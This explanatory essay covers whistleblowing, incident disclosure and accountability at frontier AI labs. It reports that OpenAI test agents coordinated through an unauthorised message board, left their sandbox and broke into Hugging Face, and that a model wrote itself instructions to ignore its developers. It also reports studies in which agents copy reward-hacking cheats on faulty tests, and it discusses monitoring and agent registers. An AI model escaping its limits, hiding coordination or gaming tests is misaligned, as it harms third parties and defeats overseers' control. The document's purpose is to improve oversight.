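In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published an open letter claiming a "right to warn" the public. They asked companies to stop banning criticism about risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct, but many of the risks they worried about were not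 yet regulated.

Two years later, only two of nine leading companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, had published a whistleblowing policy, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Google DeepMind and Meta described theirs in survey answers. The institute scored each company's policy on 29 points, such as who may use it and whether it protects people who report breaches of the company's safety framework.

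Anthropic's published policy lets staff stay fully anonymous while exchanging messages with investigators, which OpenAI's does not appear to do. In its own policy, OpenAI promises to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, while Anthropic's policy received no points for either. None of the nine companies received points for measuring how well its system works, or for checking that a reporter suffers no retaliation in the year after an investigation. The institute gave no points where it had no information, so some companies may do these things privately.

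A company's behaviour can also contradict a reasonable policy. Meta's written policy scored fairly well, but the company has used a non-disparagement agreement to stop a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her memoir. She faces a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. Current employees who read about her case may give it more weight than the company's code of conduct.

### What the law protects

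California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly meets the demands of the 2024 letter. It protects certain employees of frontier developers who report either a breach of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. They do not need to show that the danger is illegal. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation. Illinois has adopted similar terms in SB 315.

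The Californian protection has two limits. It covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another department who found a problem might have to rely on older, more general laws. The law also defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Someone who sees an early sign of trouble often cannot tell whether it could lead to anything that large.

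In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Workers can report inside the company or go straight to the authorities, and the AI Office runs a secure channel for them. They may go public if earlier reports did not lead to appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe the public faces imminent danger. If an employer punishes a worker who has made a report, the employer has to prove that it had another reason. However, the directive protects reports of breaches of law, so a report about something dangerous but lawful may not be protected.

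The United States has no equivalent federal protection for AI workers. Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who report security flaws or dangers to public safety, and stop companies from making staff sign away that protection. Congress does not appear to have passed it.

### How OpenAI missed its own warnings

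The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, which began in one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests, is the best-documented case of a warning that failed to circulate inside an AI company. The table shows how the information moved within OpenAI, based on the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer technical report published with it.

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
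|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July incident were unaware of the board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After a server failed, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it | Staff took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked known weaknesses |
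| 7 July | No new warning | Staff resumed the cybersecurity tests |
| 19–20 July | Another alarm led investigators to the agents and then to Hugging Face | OpenAI began stopping the tests and told Hugging Face |

The agents broke into Hugging Face's main systems between 11 and 13 July, about two weeks after the on-call staff let the test continue. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day, eight weeks after its staff first saw something wrong.

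According to OpenAI's account, two groups of employees had seen the message board by the end of June, but the leaders in charge on 5 July still did not know that it existed or why it mattered. Nothing in the account suggests that anyone was afraid to speak. The leaders repaired the damaged server. If they had known that agents in supposedly separate tests had been exchanging messages for weeks, they might have asked what the agents would do after the repair.

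OpenAI's explanation is that such behaviour does not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incidents. A security engineer who sees a weakness in a server closes it, and a researcher who sees a model cheating on a task adjusts the training. Here the weakness and the cheating were parts of one problem, which no single team clearly owned. The problem may have been harder to notice because staff expect a model in a hacking test to attack things.

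Pausing the test on 27 June might not have been enough unless somebody had used the time to find out why the agents were cooperating. OpenAI stopped the test in July, made repairs and restarted it within days, but the agents soon set up a new message board.

OpenAI concluded that weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early signs contributed to the incident. Its public summary states that some of these signs "should have triggered an earlier response", while the technical report uses "could have". OpenAI also acknowledged that its monitors for reading models' written reasoning were not running on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

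The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz takes a harsher view in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), writing that on several occasions staff saw the message board and decided not to interfere or tell their superiors. OpenAI's account supports this for the on-call staff in June, who chose to let the test run. For the team in May, it records only what they saw. They may have made a decision, told someone who did nothing, or not realised there was anything to decide. Mowshowitz makes a better point in noting that the report contains none of the employees' reasoning, so outsiders cannot tell which of these happened.

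The outside review that OpenAI commissioned was too narrow to fill that gap. METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, published 91 pages on the same day, mainly about how the agents had worked together through the message board. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period begins after the warnings of May, June and 5 July, so the review covered the agents' conduct much more than the staff's.

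Reason's question is useful for judging the on-call staff. If OpenAI had no rule that treated agents communicating across tests as a reason to stop, another responder would quite possibly have made the same choice. Disciplining the one on duty would mainly have taught the others to write less down. The people who decided what responders should look for had more time to think, so they bear more responsibility.

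### New rules and deadlines

OpenAI is now writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. These rules address the failures of May to July quite directly. They treat unauthorised coordination between agents as a possible warning sign in itself, so staff should no longer have to work out what it means before reporting it.

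In September the company added a process for telling the public. As Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, describe it, any employee can flag a suspected case of a model misbehaving. Safety and alignment teams review the case and put it on one of three tracks:

| Track | Time until OpenAI publishes |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
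| Larger investigation, usually a complex case involving another organisation | Longer, with no fixed limit reported |

Employees who think the reviewers wrongly kept a case private can appeal to senior leadership. OpenAI says it will lean towards publishing when it is unsure how much an incident matters.

OpenAI disclosed six incidents along with the new process, and they suggest why the company needed it. The earliest dated from the previous October, about eleven months before the disclosure. In one case, an unreleased model had written itself instructions to ignore messages from its developers. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no explicit standards for disclosure.

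A fixed deadline makes a case harder to ignore. But the shortest deadlines apply to the simplest cases, and another case like Hugging Face would probably go on the slowest track. Legal and security obligations can delay the details on any track. The final appeal also goes to the executives whose company would suffer from the publicity. It would be better to let the employee appeal to the board's safety committee, which can already halt a release.

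### Anthropic's disclosures

Anthropic discovered break-ins by its own models only after OpenAI's announcement prompted it to search its test records. It published the first three cases on 30 July. Meta disclosed a similar break-in that summer (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*).

People at OpenAI saw the warning signs but did not get them to the right colleagues. At Anthropic, as far as its published account shows, nobody had recognised the break-ins until a rival's trouble prompted a search. A better channel for raising concerns might have helped OpenAI, but it would have done little for Anthropic, whose staff did not yet know there was anything to report.

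Anthropic published its first three cases about a week after it began looking. OpenAI published a day after it understood what had happened, but Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and would have kept looking for the culprit. Anthropic deserves some credit for searching before anyone had publicly accused it. It also later withdrew an initial claim about what the models had believed, which suggests that somebody was still checking. Both companies were slow to discover the events, and Anthropic took about seven months to find its fourth case.

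The comparison also shows how one company's disclosure can help the others. If OpenAI's team had reported the message board in May, and the company had shared the news, Anthropic could have started its search two months earlier. Airlines had the same problem in 1974, when United's warning did not reach other airlines.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni about two weeks after inviting every employee to flag incidents. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reports that the company first said they had violated its protocols. On 9 October OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust". It denied that the dismissals were about safety or speaking out, and said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust".

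The researchers dispute this. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that Korbak said the company had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face incident, although talking to METR was his job. He said he had received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and the three wrote that he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

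In an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the three said they feared that the dismissals and the company's statements about them had weakened a culture in which people spoke freely about safety. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company. Nolan (2026) concludes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

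OpenAI may have been right. A company that works on dangerous capabilities has to control sensitive information, and even someone whose job is to talk to outsiders can tell them too much. The company may also have legal reasons for withholding the details. But without those details, outsiders can't judge whether the researchers made an honest mistake, followed a common practice or knowingly broke a clear rule. A just culture would treat these cases very differently.

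The effect on other staff depends more on what they believe happened than on what did happen. An employee who has to brief METR next month knows that three colleagues lost their jobs and that one of them blames his contact with METR. Unless OpenAI explains what staff may tell METR, the safest course for that employee is to say as little as possible. That would be a poor result, because OpenAI has promised outside evaluators much deeper access.

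OpenAI faced a similar dispute earlier, in April 2024, when it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said that the document contained nothing sensitive, and that the company had previously reprimanded him for sending the board a memo about weak security. Two disputed cases do not prove a pattern of retaliation, but they show how easily confidentiality rules can conflict with a duty to warn.

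SB 53 would probably not have settled the matter, because it protects reports to public authorities and to certain people inside the company, and METR is neither. OpenAI's own policy may not have helped much either. Before the dismissals, the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI no points for protecting staff who report AI risks to outside safety bodies, while Anthropic and Google received full marks.

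OpenAI could still ask someone independent, such as a retired judge, to read the evidence and publish a short finding on whether the researchers broke a clear rule and whether others had done the same without punishment. This would protect the sensitive material and answer Dekker's objection about who draws the line.

### What the AI Safety Index can show

The Future of Life Institute publishes its index twice a year. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. The governance and accountability area covers a company's legal structure and mission, its whistleblowing policy, and its record of dealing with people who raise concerns. The table also shows the institute's separate score for the quality of each whistleblowing policy.

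| Company | Governance and accountability | Whistleblowing policy, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | C | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | C− | 5.6 |
| Meta | D+ | 4.7 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.5 |
| xAI | F | 1.0 |
| Mistral | F | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.0 |
| Z.ai | F | 0.0 |

The grades are most useful for comparing what companies have committed to. An employee choosing between job offers can see that Anthropic has a published policy and that DeepSeek apparently has none. The index can also embarrass a company into publishing more, and the institute makes specific recommendations for each company.

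It is a much weaker guide to culture. The institute relies on public documents and on a survey that five of the nine companies answered, so a company can gain points by replying. Z.ai returned the survey but skipped the questions on whistleblowing, and scored zero. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify the information it uses and may undervalue safety culture.

Companies with no reports of retaliation are particularly hard to grade. The institute found no such reports at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, which could mean that staff raise concerns safely, that they are afraid to, or that no journalist has asked. Some panellists thought there was little to evaluate, while others noted the absence of known incidents. Even Anthropic's entry on reporting culture contains no example of an employee changing a decision by raising a safety concern. It lists the company's promise to stop using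 non-disparagement clauses, its support for SB 53, and the absence of known retaliation.

About a week before the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, a team at OpenAI saw agents using a message board that was not supposed to exist. No policy document or survey answer would have revealed this, and OpenAI's leaders could not have reported it in the survey if they did not know about it.

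The institute's description of good practice points to better evidence. It would like companies to publish an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. It also notes that Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens publish yearly figures on their whistleblowing systems. An AI company could similarly publish the number of serious safety reports, how long each took to reach someone who could stop the work, and how many changed a decision. These figures would not include warnings that nobody filed, so the company would also need to review its incidents and count how many began with something an employee had seen but not reported.

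## Who is accountable when AI agents do much of the work?

Employees can only report what they have seen, and people at frontier AI companies now do less of the work themselves. In September 2026 Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code, according to the stock-market prospectus that Montoro describes in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). Anthropic took the figure from its internal records and does not say whether a contribution means one line or a whole set of changes, or how much of the code people edited afterwards. From July to September, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

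Anthropic studied research and development separately in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude studied how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader rated it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means, roughly, that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did none of the work with full autonomy.

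Safety training, bonuses, conscience and fear of dismissal all influence people, so they affect a piece of work only if a person does or checks it. Checking has also become harder. If an engineer needed 20 minutes to review a colleague's daily output in 2024, reviewing 45 times as much code would take 15 hours.

Some of the judgement is moving to AI too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which Claude chose the next step at difficult moments in real research sessions. Its choice matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. In the invented launch case, the evaluator made this kind of choice when he decided to repeat the biology test with a search tool.

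A company that needs fewer employees because AI agents do the work has fewer people who can refuse an instruction. A manager who wants to switch off a monitoring tool may need an engineer to do it, and the engineer can ask why, delay or tell someone. An agent with the right permissions might do it in seconds. In the two-firm game, replacing staff with agents would reduce the internal penalty, *c*, which comes partly from staff who object or resign. But developers train models to refuse some instructions and report problems, which could offset part of that reduction. How much it offsets depends on how agents behave in groups.

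### Teams that missed sepsis cases

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, using five Claude models. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less.

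No program could meet both the detection goal and the cost goal. The 100 test patients included 28 with sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least $1,445 per patient. The agents knew both goals and had to decide how far to compromise on each.

In the teams, a manager agent divided the work into eight parts and gave each part to a coder agent. The coders could not message one another. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each model. For all five models, the team's program caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the program written by a single agent using the same model. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model, and about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

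In a second task, the agents built a program to recommend popular news articles without spreading misinformation. This time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A company therefore cannot infer how a team will behave from how capable its model is or from how the team behaved on a different task.

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had another Claude model read the transcripts and note whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than single agents. The table shows the improvement over an ordinary team, in percentage points of sepsis cases caught, across the five models. The last column shows the improvement that remains after the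 researchers allowed for differences in testing, noticing and fixing.

| Arrangement | Improvement over an ordinary team | Improvement left after the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

Most of the single agent's advantage disappears after the adjustment, which fits the researchers' explanation. But they did not assign these behaviours, so something else may have caused both the extra testing and the better programs. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

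The manager made one of the eight coders the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file. This usually helped, but not with every model. Before dividing the work, the manager also wrote the safety document, which set out what the whole program had to achieve. On its own, the document helped modestly and inconsistently, probably by making coders more cautious about their own parts, since they did not test the whole program any more often. On the sepsis task, only the lead and document together reliably brought teams back to the single agent's level. Together they also did so on the news task, except with Opus 4.6, where they closed only part of the gap.

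Several plausible remedies were unreliable. The group chat helped somewhat on the sepsis task with two of the models, but chance could explain its average effect in the table. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems. Telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for the whole program did not either. This is close to the problem of many hands, and naming one agent as responsible worked better.

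The researchers also had agents write consulting proposals, some for dubious purposes such as evading sanctions. With Opus 4.1, teams wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent did. Adding an ethics lead from outside the chain of delegation raised the teams' ethics scores above the single agent's. The US Navy's technical authority is similarly independent of the submarine programme's manager.

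An agent's tendency to stick to its own part is partly a safeguard. Developers train agents to follow instructions closely because an agent that takes the initiative can do harm, as OpenAI's agents did when they left their test and broke into Hugging Face. A safety lead is a reasonable compromise because only one agent has permission to look beyond its own part.

### How cheating spreads

Agents in a team can also pick up bad habits from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied agents that pass a test by exploiting a flaw in it. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and fixed the predictions and analysis before each one. About 80% of the agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, and the rest ran on five other commercial models.

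Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. Agents were instructed not to write code to get around a test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated anyway. Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' code, where an automatic check had marked code that passed the tests as accepted. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Across ten comparisons, an accepted cheat multiplied the odds of cheating (the number of cheats divided by the number of honest submissions) by 119, with a 95% confidence interval of 72 to 197.

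In the first round, 33% of team members cheated, even though the record was still empty and gave them no bad example to follow. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions, which said that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Of 68 single agents that read that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team members that saw an empty record without the sentence. Sales targets can have a similar effect on people, who may conclude that meeting the target matters more than following the rules.

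Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission, but even a rejected one shows them how to pass a test that can't be passed without cheating. That would explain why they copied rejected cheats too.

Warnings worked best before a cheat was marked as accepted. After an honest agent pointed out the faulty test in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record did not show whether the earlier cheat had been accepted, compared with 82% if it was marked as accepted. In another experiment with an unmarked cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. A company could therefore wait to accept code until it has passed hidden tests, as Vaid recommends, and honest agents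 have had time to object.

The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and one planted agent in each network always cheated. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. By the last round, 30% of agents were cheating, but the figure was 12% where honest agents posted warnings.

These rates do not apply to every model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so a company should not assume that one developer's agents will not copy cheats. All the experiments used programming problems with a faulty test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat.

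### Where agents differ from employees

People also leave problems to one another. In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané let students overhear what sounded like someone having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before it ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. The students may have expected someone else to act, or feared looking foolish. Each coder agent had one part of a program and an instruction to finish it, which could produce the same neglect without fear or embarrassment.

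The agent acting as safety lead improved the results even though it had no salary or career to lose, so its assignment and authority must have been enough. Changes to tasks and powers may therefore work for agents as well as people. There is much less reason to expect this of measures that rely on pay or fear of dismissal.

Habits also persist differently in AI agents than in human groups, whose cultures are hard to change partly because members teach their assumptions to newcomers. In one of Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. A company can therefore often remove an agent's bad habit by starting a new session. But the habit might return through shared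 files, or last longer if the next model learns from accepted cheats, a possibility Vaid leaves open.

Agents that run on the same model are also more alike than colleagues are. A human reviewer may spot a colleague's mistake because she trained elsewhere or has seen a similar failure, but an agent reviewing code written by a copy of itself may well miss the same things. This could be one reason mutual review did so little in the sepsis teams. All the agents in each team used the same model, so the study cannot show whether a team with different models would do better.

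Agents are easier to manage than people in one respect, because researchers can run the same team 30 times, change one instruction and run it another 30 times. The Turkish trial of workplace climate had only 20 companies, and nobody could reset them. A frontier company could therefore have better evidence about how to organise its agents than its staff, provided it tests the agents on realistic work and repeats the tests whenever it changes the model.

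An AI agent can be responsible for a task, but it cannot be accountable in the way a person can. The company can ask it for an explanation, which may be wrong, and can correct it or shut it down. But the agent has no licence, income or reputation that a regulator or court could take away, so somebody who has these must answer for what it does.

### An entry in the agent register

Rosenbacke and colleagues describe an agent as an instruction that keeps running. It may run every night, read new information and act on it long after the person who set it up has changed jobs. It stores that person's instruction but not the purpose behind it. They cite a 2026 survey in which 82% of organisations had discovered unapproved agents on their systems, and only about a fifth had a procedure for shutting down old ones. They treat these figures as rough because the survey was done for a company that sells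 control tools.

Their remedy is a register of agents. Each agent has a named human owner, who writes its purpose in one line. The agent gets only the permissions that purpose requires, and it stops on a fixed date unless someone renews it. An outside system, never the agent itself, logs the agent's actions. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a power of attorney, which gives a named person limited authority in writing and can be revoked.

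In the launch case, the company might use an agent to repeat the biology test on every new version of the model. Its entry could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | The head of evaluations, by name |
| Purpose | Find out whether each new version could help someone cause biological harm, using the tools that customers will have |
| Permissions | Read the 200 questions, query the model inside the test environment and add results to one folder. No internet access, no access to the grading program and no power to start other agents |
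| Expiry | 31 March, unless the owner renews it |
| Log | The test server and network equipment record every action, and the agent cannot edit the records |

Knowing the purpose of an instruction helps when circumstances change. Suppose an agent is instructed to run the standard test, and in February the company gives customers a search tool. The agent will keep reporting the lower score, as instructed. Anyone who compares the instruction with its purpose can see that the test no longer serves that purpose.

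The expiry date forces somebody to make that comparison, but if the head of evaluations leaves in March and nobody renews the entry, the company loses a safety check. For an agent like this one, the company should warn a deputy before the entry expires and hold any launch until the test is running again.

The register also lists only the permissions the owner intended, and an agent's real access may be wider, as it was in Anthropic's tests that were supposed to be offline. The company has to enforce the limits in its systems and measure agents' actual access, or the entry could be wrong.

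A more basic weakness is that the register lists agents one at a time. Each of the nine agents in a sepsis team could have a sensible purpose and modest permissions, but the finished program could still miss patients. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages between tests that were supposed to be separate, which nobody could have learned from a single entry. A company should add an entry for each group of agents that share files or messages, and make one person accountable for the combined result.

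### One owner, thousands of agents

Suppose one person owns 2,000 different agents, each with a 90-day expiry. About 31 would come up for renewal every working day. At ten minutes each, renewals alone would take more than five hours a day, so the owner would soon start approving them unread. An owner with 40 agents would have about three renewals a week, which is manageable.

Reading what the agents did is harder still. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, IT之家 reports. One monitoring system checks actions before they happen and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 that month. Another examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, but only the 50 or so with the highest priority go to a human reviewer. At ten minutes each, one person could read those 50 in about a day, but reading all 100,000 would take more than 400 people working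 full-time. Most of the flagged transcripts may be harmless, but people rely on software to choose which 50 they read.

An owner can fairly answer only for the choices behind the agents' decisions, such as what the agents were for, what they could access, which monitor watched them and what happened when it raised an alarm. So one person could perhaps own thousands of agents under a single entry if they all do the same job within the same tight limits. Thousands of agents with different jobs and broad access would need many more owners.

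Identical agents do not fail independently. If each of 2,000 agents had a one-in-a-million chance of a serious error on a given day, and the errors were independent, the owner could expect one about every 500 days. If the agents all shared the same flaw, or copied one another, the owner might see no errors for years and then 2,000 in one afternoon. Limits on what the whole group can spend, delete or connect to would therefore protect the company better than limits on each agent alone.

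Before signing the entry, an owner should be able to state the worst the agents could do together and how quickly someone could stop them. If the owner cannot, the company should reduce the agents' access or divide the agents among more people. An executive who insists on running them anyway should have to sign the entry too, because otherwise the owner would be there mainly to take the blame.
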